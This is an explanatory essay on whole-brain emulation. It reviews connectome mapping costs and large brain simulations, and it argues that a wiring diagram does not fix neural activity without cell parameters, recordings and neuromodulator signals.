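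Mapping has better prospects, because preserved tissue doesn't move and researchers can take as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mammals are still much more expensive. Software traces the neurons through the images, but people have to correct its mistakes, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours for a large mouse neuron. Schons estimates that these corrections alone cost about $1,000 per rodent neuron. To get a whole connectome for around a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

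The mouse target no longer looks absurd. In 2025 Google researchers released PATHFINDER, a program that checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape, and reported that it let people correct the tracing of 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that held for a whole brain, the $1,000 cost would fall to about $12. The human target would still be a thousand times lower than that.

Storage is a similar problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ image points. At two bytes per point, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres fills an exabyte, which is a million terabytes. A human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, between an eighth and a sixth of the world's digital storage in 2025. One compression method shrinks such images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would bring a human brain down to around 20 exabytes.

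Modelling depends on the other two. Whole-brain models now exist for small animals, including the worm and the fly, but the most careful mouse models cover single regions. One, from the Allen Institute in Seattle, represents a column of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. A core of 52,000 is modelled in detail, and the rest are simple point neurons. Its builders adjusted the connections until the model's activity matched recordings from live mice. They could do this because good recordings of that region existed, but there are no comparable recordings of a whole mouse brain.

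### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, long before anyone had mapped the wiring of a large piece of mammalian brain. In a 2009 talk, he announced that a supercomputer could model the brain within ten years (Bernard, 2021). According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, he wanted to understand the brain, rely less on animal experiments and find better treatments for mental disorders; AGI wasn't his stated reason.

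The project's biggest recent model, from 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses and covers part of a rat's somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch. The team placed digital neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of tissue, divided each neuron into many compartments, and tuned its ion channels until it fired like a real one. They had no connectome for this tissue, so they connected neurons wherever their branches came close together, then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements.

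The model matched biology well in some respects. Its spontaneous activity resembled that of living animals, and when the team simulated a touch to the whiskers, the timing of its response was realistic to within milliseconds. It also reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers had switched off chosen cells with light. But the team had to approximate the inputs from the rest of the brain, and they tested the model partly against data from other cortical areas. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objects that wiring of this kind is realistic only in a statistical sense. As with any model fitted to recordings, different settings might have matched equally well. The model also has about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain.

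In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with Markram as its leading figure. Scientific American later put its funding at a billion euros. The Scientist's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project* reported in 2014 that more than 250 European researchers had signed an open letter to the Commission, and the number of signatories later passed 800. They wrote that the project was "not on course", asked for a careful review of its science and management before any renewal, and threatened not to apply for its money. Many objected to spending so much on a computer simulation while leaving out research on cognition.

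The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, but it left useful things behind. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, from EBRAINS, the research platform that grew out of the project, lists data, models, software tools and neuromorphic hardware (chips with circuits that work somewhat like neurons). One tool, the simulator NEST, is now part of a standard test for computer processors, according to EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*. These are reasonable results for neuroscience, but they aren't what Markram promised in 2009. The outcome is weak evidence against emulation, because the project never had the recordings or wiring data that an emulation needs.

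The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung complained early on, in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, that Blue Brain had no well-defined way to judge success. A simulation indistinguishable from a real brain would clearly succeed, but before reaching that point its builders needed some way to know if they were getting closer. Zanichelli and colleagues still count the lack of agreed tests among the field's main problems.

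### The supercomputer runs

Other groups have aimed for size first. The table lists the main runs, with the Blue Brain model for comparison.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Computing time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 578 seconds |
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 65 to 119 seconds |
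| Rat somatosensory cortex, Blue Brain, 2024 | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Multi-compartment | – |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | About 32 seconds |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point neurons | About 15 seconds |
| Human brain, LineShine computer, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | – |

The cerebellum holds most of a person's neurons and helps to control movement. Tadashi Yamazaki's group gave their model of it about 80 synapses per neuron on average. The model's resting activity was similar to that of real cells, and it reproduced the firing behind one reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene.

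The Fudan group tuned their model until its simulated brain-scan signals resembled a person's real ones. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the group had fitted the model to scans and each point in its anatomical data was a cube three millimetres on a side, which holds roughly two million neurons. A model can match the average activity of those neurons while getting almost every individual one wrong.

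The mouse cortex simulation has far more detail in each cell. Researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan ran it on the Fugaku supercomputer, and the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo reports that it covers 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron while the cortex is at rest. The speed in the table comes from an academic's blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side, told GeekWire that running the model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." He thinks simulations at the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible, but that making them realistic will take much more experimental data.

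*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model so far. The team ran it on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen and used brain scans to set how many neurons go in each small region and how strongly the regions connect. They simulated a healthy and an epileptic brain at rest. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, the healthy version fired steadily and the epileptic one in irregular clusters. The model has 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the 100 to 1,000 trillion estimated for a human brain.

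A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany may match that number of synapses soon. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of a human cortex. This is an estimate from smaller tests on up to 1,024 chips. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the group plans the full run.

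### Why size alone produced no cognition

None of these models can hold a conversation or solve a puzzle, and there was never much reason to expect them to. A large number of neurons does not by itself produce human abilities. An elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Abilities depend on how the neurons connect and behave, and the large models mostly fill in those details with averages and random numbers.

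In CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues save memory by not storing most of the model's synapses. When a neuron fires, the program regenerates its connections, with their strengths and delays, from a random seed, and gets the same ones every time. In a test, this and a more compact index cut the memory needed to about a fifth. The method works because the wiring contains no information beyond the regional statistics and the seed. No seed could regenerate a real person's wiring. If memories and skills lie in the particular pattern and strength of someone's synapses, as most neuroscientists think, a model like this has none. Even the fly model lost most of its ability to find odours when its connections were shuffled.

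A large language model is in much the same position before training. It has all its parameters, but they are random, so it produces gibberish. Training makes it useful, and the biggest brain models have no equivalent. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they judged that biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain. The synapses in their model never change, so it couldn't learn even with a body and a teacher.

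The Fudan model would be too slow to learn much anyway. At its slowest, it needed about 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, so a day of experience would take four months and a twenty-year upbringing nearly 2,400 years. Slow runs also make it hard to correct a model by trial and error. Bossard and colleagues point out that large spiking models are poorly suited to trying many settings or fitting a particular person, and a human-scale model has trillions of settings. Faster computers would speed up the trials, but researchers would still need recordings to determine which settings were right.

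## Why wiring alone does not fix a brain's activity

The largest brain models use averaged or random wiring, so a complete and accurate connectome would improve them a lot. But a working model would also need parameter values that a connectome does not include.

| What a model needs | Does a connectome contain it? | What modellers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes | Read it from the map |
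| Number of synapses per connection | Roughly | Count them, with some errors |
| Sign (excitatory or inhibitory) | Not directly | Infer it from the likely neurotransmitter |
| Strength of each synapse | No | Assume that strength rises with the number of synapses |
| Speed of each cell and synapse | No | Use a textbook value or fit one |
| Excitability of each cell | No | Use a textbook value or fit one |

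Two models can share a connectome but use different values for the numbers it leaves out. If they then behave differently, a researcher cannot use the connectome to choose between them. This is underdetermination, in which the known facts fit many models that behave differently. The review *Connectomes* (2026) describes a simulation built from a connectome as "a twin of the wiring", run under assumed dynamics.

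The argument is sound, but it doesn't by itself show how big the problem is. If every plausible set of numbers produced roughly the same activity, the missing numbers would matter little.

### A neuron that excites itself

The smallest useful example is a single neuron with synapses onto itself. If r is its activity, then

τ · dr/dt = −r + g · w · r

Here w is the number of synapses and g is the strength of each one. The time constant τ and the leak, −r, work as they do in the integrate-and-fire neuron, and the last term is what the neuron feeds back to itself. Collecting the terms gives

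dr/dt = −(1 − g · w) · r / τ

When g · w is below 1, activity therefore fades with a time constant of τ / (1 − g · w). Suppose the neuron has 10 synapses, τ is 20 milliseconds, and r starts at 1. Only g changes:

| g | g · w | What happens | Activity after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Fades with a time constant of 40 ms | Practically zero |
| 0.099 | 0.99 | Fades with a time constant of 2 s | 0.61 |
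| 0.11 | 1.1 | Grows without limit | 148 |

All three neurons have the same connectome, but they respond to input differently. The first neuron's response fades almost at once. The second could serve as a short-term memory, for example of a light that flashed a second ago. The third neuron's activity keeps growing, though a real cell would hit its maximum firing rate.

The memory also works only if g has a very precise value. If an experimenter measured 0.099 with an error of 5 percent either way, the true neuron might lose its activity in about a third of a second or run away. The synapse count must be right too, because the memory neuron also runs away with 11 synapses instead of 10.

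This example is close to a tipping point. Many circuits are probably less sensitive, but large models can be close to one too. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, modelled all the vision-related areas of the macaque cortex and found that many excitatory cells in the deep layers hardly fired. When they raised the outside input to those cells by a few percent, the network jumped to unrealistically high activity. In their mathematical approximation of the model, the jump came at an increase of 0.8 percent. They fixed the problem with small changes to the wiring, within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, so in this case knowledge of the activity helped to correct the anatomy.

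### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much a real circuit's activity can vary when its wiring is fixed but its synapse strengths and ion channel densities are not. They modeled the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern of bursts that a small cluster of neurons sends to muscles in a lobster's stomach. Their model had three cells, a pacemaker and two followers, joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They used five or six versions of each cell, with different ion channel densities, and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to strong enough to practically override the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

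About four million of these circuits, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst and the gaps between them. On all 15 measures, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, fell within the animals' range. Two of these had nearly the same rhythm, even though every cell and synapse property that the researchers plotted differed between them by at least a factor of three.

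The same simulations also show directly that wiring can leave a circuit's activity undetermined. Prinz and colleagues present five circuits with identical synapse strengths but different cells. In one, a follower fires constantly while the other two cells stay silent. In another, the followers burst in the wrong order, and in a third the rhythm is right. A connectome could not distinguish these circuits, even if it included the strength of every synapse. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of an extended version of this model, found that the rhythm survives changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own currents, which a connectome does not record.

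Hundreds of thousands of settings gave a normal rhythm, so a brain emulation may not need the exact values from one animal. But about 98 percent of the settings failed. Prinz and colleagues conclude that the output depends on how the values combine, so a modeller can't simply pick a typical value for each one. Circuits that match under one condition might also behave differently under another. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to keep working when neuromodulators change its properties could narrow the set of workable settings.

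In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Thomas Nowotny and Mikhail Rabinovich question whether a database of models is the right way to find out how much real animals vary. This is a fair objection, since a lobster might use only a small part of the range that works. But someone with only the wiring diagram still wouldn't know which part the lobster uses.

### What a few recordings add

Recording even some of a brain's neurons can narrow the range of activity that its wiring allows. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out when a small sample of neurons is enough.

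The researchers used two artificial networks, a teacher and a student, in which neurons feed back to each other. The teacher stands for the brain. The student has the teacher's full connectome, but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as gain (how strongly a neuron responds to input) and bias (how active it is without input). They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. They tried this on several networks, including two based on fly connectomes, one for a movement circuit in the larva and one for the adult's head-direction system, which tracks which way the fly is facing.

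The longer version of the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task. As with the self-exciting neuron, changing a neuron's gain changes the effect of all its connections, so two networks with identical wiring can settle, oscillate or hold a memory differently. Recordings from a small subset of neurons removed the ambiguity, and the student's activity then agreed with the teacher's. A lab can also use the theory to rank which neurons to record first.

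The number of neurons to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns that make it up, and not on the size of the network. If 1,000 neurons always act in mixtures of five patterns, recording a few neurons reveals a lot about the rest. The connectome is still essential, because predictions of the unrecorded neurons failed without it. That makes sense, since a network of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 gains and 1,000 biases to find, but a million possible connections.

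This result is encouraging for brain emulation, but the student had a perfect connectome and the right kind of equations, and neither is guaranteed for a real brain. The activity of a brain that does the full range of human cognitive work also probably has far more dimensions than that of a circuit that tracks heading, so the sample might have to be large.

The recording method also affects what researchers can infer. Suppose the self-exciting neuron's activity fades with a time constant of 40 milliseconds. A τ of 20 milliseconds and a g of 0.05 would produce this, but so would a τ of 10 milliseconds and a g of 0.075. Researchers could tell these apart by injecting a constant input I, which makes activity settle at I / (1 − g · w). It would settle at twice the input in the first case and four times the input in the second.

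### The fly's motion detectors

The best evidence that a connectome can reveal activity comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used a model built without any recordings of neural activity to predict what individual types of neuron do.

The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The team assumed that all cells of one type have the same time constant and resting voltage, and that all synapses from one type to another have the same strength. They used data on which neurotransmitters and receptors each type makes to determine whether synapses excite or inhibit. This left only 734 unknown numbers, which the team trained until the model could accurately estimate how things move in short video clips. They repeated the training 50 times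 from different starting points and focused on the ten best models.

The ten models were tested against results from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Taken together, the models gave the right preference for all 32 cell types where experiments had established it. They also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that the cells feeding into them do not. The models made some mistakes, such as getting the response of one input cell, Tm4, the wrong way round.

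Training on the assumed task mostly supplied the timing. When the team kept the full connectome but chose the 734 numbers at random, the model still predicted which cells prefer brighter or darker light, so the wiring and the signs must carry much of that information. But it predicted poorly which cells detect motion, and in which direction. In the trained model, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from one place and slower inhibition from a neighbouring one. An edge moving in the preferred direction excites the cell before the inhibition arrives, while an edge moving the other way brings the two signals closer together in time, so they cancel. This depends on how fast the cells respond, which the connectome leaves out and training had to find. Training wasn't enough by itself either, because models given only which cell types connect, without the detailed arrangement, predicted activity badly.

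Sparse wiring helped because each missing connection rules out some ways of detecting motion, and fewer than one in a thousand possible pairs of neurons in the model connect. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this idea on small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a copy only the original network's wiring, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 percent did. When the copy also received rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls between these two cases because synapse counts give relative connection strengths but not absolute ones.

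Even so, T4c cells, which respond to upward motion in a real fly, behaved differently across the 50 models. They preferred upward motion in one group, with an average task error of 5.297, downward motion in another, with an error of 5.316, and neither in a third, with an error of 5.357. The correct group scored best, but its error was less than half a percent below that of the group that preferred downward motion. One measurement from a live fly resolves the ambiguity, and choosing the models with the right T4c preference also gives the right behaviour for two of the cells that feed into T4c, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory would predict.

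Lappalainen and colleagues' result refutes the stronger claim that a connectome reveals little about what neurons do. The weaker claim, that wiring alone is not enough, still holds, because the model also relied on the signs of the connections, the division into cell types and the task. The task is the hardest of these to supply for other parts of a brain. Researchers already knew that this part of the fly's eye detects motion, but nobody can specify what a patch of human prefrontal cortex does precisely enough to train a model on it. The fly's visual system also does more than detect motion, and Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, call the method a workaround, because a different task might require different parameter values.

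The task alone doesn't fully determine a network's activity either. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three simple tasks, such as reproducing a time interval. Networks that performed equally well in training had found different methods, and often behaved differently on inputs outside the training range. In the simplest case, networks of two neurons had to reach a certain state at a certain moment. Some settled there, others kept circling near it, and others passed through it before their activity faded to zero.

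If engineers have to train a copied brain on intelligent behaviour to find the parameters its wiring doesn't specify, then its intelligence comes partly from the training. This route to AGI would then look more like ordinary machine learning with an unusual network.

### Does the real wiring beat a scrambled one?

Researchers often test the value of a connectome by scrambling it and seeing whether the model gets worse. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, repeated such tests on three fly circuits while varying the unmeasured parameters. One was a 155-neuron model of the head-direction system, which should keep a bump of activity going in the dark to mark the fly's heading. The model did so in 42 percent of 400 parameter settings with the real wiring, in 10 and 5 percent with two milder scrambles, and in none with two thorough ones. The wiring clearly matters in this circuit, but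 the model still failed in more than half the settings with the real wiring.

The second circuit was the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. When Liu tuned the settings until the model with real wiring could learn, one part of that wiring did better than a scrambled version, but the scrambled version did better when Liu allowed only settings consistent with separate measurements of the cells. The result depended on a single number, the share of active cells that belong to one subtype. Brain imaging puts that share at about 44 percent, and near that value the real wiring learned in only 1 of 120 settings. Since flies do learn, Liu concludes that the model is missing something.

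The third test, on Lappalainen and colleagues' model, shows how this can happen. Liu rotated all the model's connections by 180 degrees, which leaves a network that can do the task nearly as well as the original. But with the original's trained numbers, the rotated network did worse than a scrambled one in all 50 models. The numbers suited the wiring they were trained with, so the test measured how well the numbers and wiring fit each other. Minnick and colleagues' shuffling test may have the same problem, because its settings came from work on the intact wiring, though the gap they found was very large.

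### A chip that ran from its wiring

People have made one complex machine, the MOS 6502 processor, run from a wiring diagram. The 6502 was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Its original paper designs are lost. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how the Visual6502 project recovered the circuit from photographs.

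The team that reverse-engineered the MOS 6502 chip photographed its surface, stripped it down to the bottom layer and photographed it again. They traced the outline of every feature in each layer from the two images, then used simple rules about which shapes overlap to list every wire and transistor. They made only eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught them along the way, and the simulated chip worked as soon as the drawing was finished. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, a fairly generic and trivial circuit simulator was enough to run the list of 3,510 transistors.

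Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the Visual6502 circuit to simulate a 6502 chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation treats every transistor as a switch that connects two wires when a third carries a high voltage. They point out that the perfect simulation depended on knowing each transistor's input-output rule. Neurons are far more complicated, partly random, and come in hundreds of types, whereas the chip has one type of transistor. Someone who had the 6502's wiring but didn't know what a transistor does would be in roughly the position of a neuroscientist with a connectome.

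The chip also supports part of the case for emulation. The simulator follows the transistors, so it would work for someone who had no theory of how a processor runs a game. But Jonas and Kording then showed how hard it is to get such a theory from the simulation. They treated the simulated chip as a brain and applied the standard methods of neuroscience, and none of the methods recovered the chip's real design, even with complete data on every transistor. For example, they removed the transistors one at a time and found that 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 were needed for all three games, and the remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games. A careless researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, when in fact these parts do simple jobs such as adding numbers. These results are a problem for Koene's hope that an emulated brain would supply new ideas for AI,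 although a simulated brain would at least let researchers run experiments that are impossible on a living one.

For neurons, the equivalent of the transistor rule would predict function from structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn this rule from small animals. Kording and colleagues call their version a compiler and propose to learn it from data. It would use images of wiring, cell shapes and the positions of particular molecules to estimate likely values for each synapse and each part of a cell, along with their uncertainty. Researchers can already infer which neurotransmitter a synapse uses from electron microscope images, and in some types of connection, synapse size and cell type predict a substantial part of the variation in strength. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some that look normal are silent.

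To learn the rule, a program needs examples in which researchers have stimulated a piece of tissue, measured its responses and then imaged the same piece in molecular detail. Kording and colleagues think the examples would have to cover hundreds of classes of cells and synapses, each under several conditions, and no such collection exists. Researchers wouldn't need to record whole brains, because the rule is about components, and once it works they could apply it to any brain they can image. Kording and colleagues suggest trying it first on the retina, where scientists know the cell types well and can control the input exactly, and accept that failure there would mean the whole approach fails.

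The worm has few enough neurons to study one by one, so it may be possible to measure how each one behaves instead of finding a general rule. *Generation of biophysical neuron model parameters from recorded electrophysiological responses* proposes adding each neuron's measured electrical behaviour to the connectome. Measuring every neuron isn't practical for a human brain.

Even a good rule would have to account for neuromodulators, which change how a neuron responds, whereas a transistor in the 6502 chip always follows the same rule. Preserved tissue also does not reveal exactly which state the brain was in. Kording and colleagues would therefore have the compiler give different values for different chemical conditions, so researchers would have to vary those conditions while collecting the examples.

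## Signals that a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuromodulators can make a neuron respond to the same input differently from one minute to the next. Even with a complete connectome and a good model of every cell, a researcher who didn't know which modulators were present could therefore predict the wrong activity.

### How a neuromodulator works

Many neurons store neuropeptides, or monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin, in small packets called dense-core vesicles. When the neuron is active, some of these vesicles fuse with its outer membrane and release their contents, often away from any synapse. In this process, called extrasynaptic signalling, the molecules drift through the fluid between cells and can reach receivers that don't share a synapse with the sender.

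A cell responds to a chemical signal only if it has a matching receptor. At a fast synapse, the receptor is usually an ion channel that opens as soon as the transmitter binds to it. Most receptors for neuromodulators instead start chemical reactions inside the cell that alter its existing ion channels or synapses.

For example, the integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier never fired when 5-millivolt inputs came every 10 milliseconds, because its voltage levelled off at 12.7 millivolts, below the 15-millivolt threshold. If a modulator closed a quarter of the cell's leak channels, the time constant would rise from 20 to about 27 milliseconds and the cell would fire on the eighth input, though it would still need those inputs to fire. Modulators can change synapses too. In the neuron with ten synapses onto itself, activity faded almost at once after an input when each synapse had a strength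 of 0.05, but a modulator that raised the strength to 0.099 would turn the neuron into a short-term memory.

### One circuit, several rhythms

Neuroscientists worked out much of this in the stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of a crab or lobster. In the crab, it has about 27 neurons and produces two main rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which Prinz and colleagues modelled in the lobster, runs continuously. The gastric mill rhythm, which moves teeth inside the stomach, comes and goes and depends on modulators. The two circuits share so many connections that they have no clear border, and many neurons can fire in time with either rhythm.

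Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, describe how a single neuron, MCN1, affects both the pyloric and gastric mill circuits. Signals from the stomach activate MCN1, which releases two peptides, proctolin and CabTRP. Both switch on the same inward current, but in different cells. Proctolin mainly excites the pyloric circuit and can start it from silence. CabTRP acts on some pyloric cells and on a key cell of the gastric mill circuit, and the gastric mill rhythm depends on this peptide. MCN1 therefore changes the stomach's movements without changing the wiring.

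Modulators can affect every neuron and every synapse in the ganglion. Some synapses have no effect until a modulator strengthens them, and some cells that normally fire steadily begin to fire in bursts. In one experiment, researchers used a computer to link two neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect, injecting the currents that a pair of inhibitory synapses would have produced. The cells fired in turn, and changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or one of the cells' own currents greatly altered the length of the cycle. Modulators can produce differences within a single animal like those that Prinz and colleagues explored by simulating millions of circuits.

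### Many possible circuits in one diagram

If modulators can do this, a wiring diagram describes many possible circuits, and an animal uses only some of them at any moment. The worm's response to touch is a good test of how far the diagram can narrow them down, because researchers used the diagram to plan their experiments. They killed candidate neurons with a laser and checked whether the worm still moved away from a light touch. This identified the neurons that matter, but synapse counts were a poor guide to which connections matter. The neurons that sense a touch on the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes is essential for the response, and the link to it consists of two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For a touch on the head, the essential link accounts for 2 of the 58 synapses. The other synapses may matter for other behaviours, which is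 consistent with one diagram containing many circuits.

A sensory neuron called ADL shows the ambiguity more directly. When it detects a certain pheromone, its chemical synapses drive the worm away, while its gap junctions encourage the worm to gather with others. The diagram includes both pathways but doesn't show which will dominate. The cell that collects the gap-junction signals has a neuropeptide receptor that can quieten it, so the outcome depends partly on neuropeptide signalling.

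Eve Marder, who worked on the lobster simulations, adds that a signal can often reach the same neuron by several routes. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, describes a model of five neurons in which three different changes to the synapses had almost the same effect on the rhythm, so no one could tell from the rhythm alone which synapses had changed. In the early 1980s, Marder's group found that nine different circuits of three types of lobster neuron all fitted their recordings. They identified the real one by killing selected cells with light. Marder concludes that a connectome is necessary for understanding a circuit but not enough.

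Most of this evidence comes from animals with very few neurons, where each cell may have to do several jobs. Larger brains might have less need to reuse their circuits, but the vertebrate retina, which has millions of neurons, also changes with its chemistry. Around dawn, some retinal cells release dopamine, which closes gap junctions and switches the retina from night vision to day vision.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

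Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much of the signalling in a whole nervous system can be explained by its wiring. They engineered worms in which every neuron contained a protein that activates the cell under purple light, a calcium-sensitive protein that glows when the cell is active, and coloured labels that identify the cell. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds with a beam about the size of a cell, and watched how the others responded.

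Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They call the 1,310 pairs (6 percent) that passed a strict test for a reliable response "functionally connected". The signal may have passed through other neurons, and the shortest route through the wiring averaged 2.1 connections. About 11 percent of the functional connections were inhibitory. In a separate test, a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse showed no response.

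The team then simulated the same experiment in a model built from the connectome, setting the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign from gene expression, and using common assumptions about timing. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but across all pairs the fit was very poor. The model's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. When the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without allowing any new connections, the fit improved but remained poor.

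To test whether extrasynaptic signals were part of the reason, the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents. The model based on wiring predicted these worms better than it predicted normal ones, though still badly. This is what we would expect if normal worms use signals that the wiring diagram omits.

The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three types make receptors for peptides that RID makes. In a wider search, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. These pairs are candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling, and their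 connections were about as fast as other functional connections. The Transmitter reports that the peptides helped to carry signals within a second of stimulation, about as quickly as ordinary transmitters. Modellers therefore can't assume that neuropeptides have only slow, background effects.

The 53 pairs are only about 4 percent of the functional connections, though Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound. Their worms also crawled unusually slowly, at about 0.02 millimetres per second on the drug that switches on the light-sensitive protein, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Some of the model's failure may come from its assumptions about timing and cell properties.

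### What later models made of the data

A later model gets much more out of the wiring. It appears in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* and has roughly this form:

x(t + 1) = W · x(t) + noise

Here, x lists the activity of every neuron and W holds the connection strengths. An entry in W can be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse. The researchers fitted the strengths to recordings of worms during stimulation, then tested the model's predictions against recordings of worms not used in the fitting. Signals can still travel through other neurons between two that share no synapse. If A affects B with a strength of 0.5 and B affects C with a strength of 0.4, then A affects C with a strength of 0.2 two steps later.

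The model's predictions correlated with measured responses 92 percent as strongly as responses in one group of worms correlated with those in another. If the correlation between groups were 0.5, for example, the model's would be 0.46. Models with scrambled wiring did much worse, and adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve the predictions. This seems to conflict with Randi and colleagues' results, because it suggests that most of the earlier failure came from not knowing how strong the connections were, rather than from missing connections.

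The mutant experiment still shows that extrasynaptic signals exist, because removing the release mechanism removed particular responses. But a fitted model can hide these signals. If two neurons share a synapse and also exchange a peptide, the fitting procedure will combine both effects in one number. It can also attribute a peptide's effect to a chain of synapses that happens to join the same two cells. Fitting the model to normal worms and then using it to predict the mutants' responses would help test for this. If some of the fitted strengths represent peptide effects, the predictions should be worse for the mutants.

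Both results also describe worms that were held still. Randi and colleagues found that the response between the same two neurons could vary in strength, timing and even sign from one trial to the next, partly because of the animal's state. A single set of strengths can't reproduce that variation, so the model's success doesn't show how well one set would work for a worm that is hungry, asleep or looking for a mate.

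Researchers now test other models against these measurements as well. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) uses them as the target for a simulation of 188 head neurons that takes its structure from the connectome.

### Maps of chemical signals

Researchers can also map the chemical signals. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, added monoamines and some neuropeptides to the worm's wiring diagram. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a much larger map of neuropeptides. From laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors, they selected 92 pairings of peptide and receptor genes, then looked up which neurons express each gene. They counted two neurons as connected if one makes the peptide, the other makes its receptor, and their fibres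 lie close enough together.

It is uncertain how close two neurons must be for a peptide to carry a signal between them. The strictest version allowed signals only between neurons in physical contact, but 21 of the 23 receptors examined were found in at least one neuron that touches no cell making the matching peptide. The team therefore used two looser versions. The short-range version requires both neurons to have fibres in the same nerve bundle, and the mid-range version requires only that they have fibres in the same part of the body.

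| Network in the worm | Share of possible connections present | Neurons in the highly connected core |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% | 11 |
| Monoamines | 2.4% | Fewer than 20 |
| Neuropeptides, short range | 34% | 156 |
| Neuropeptides, mid-range | 44% | 166 |

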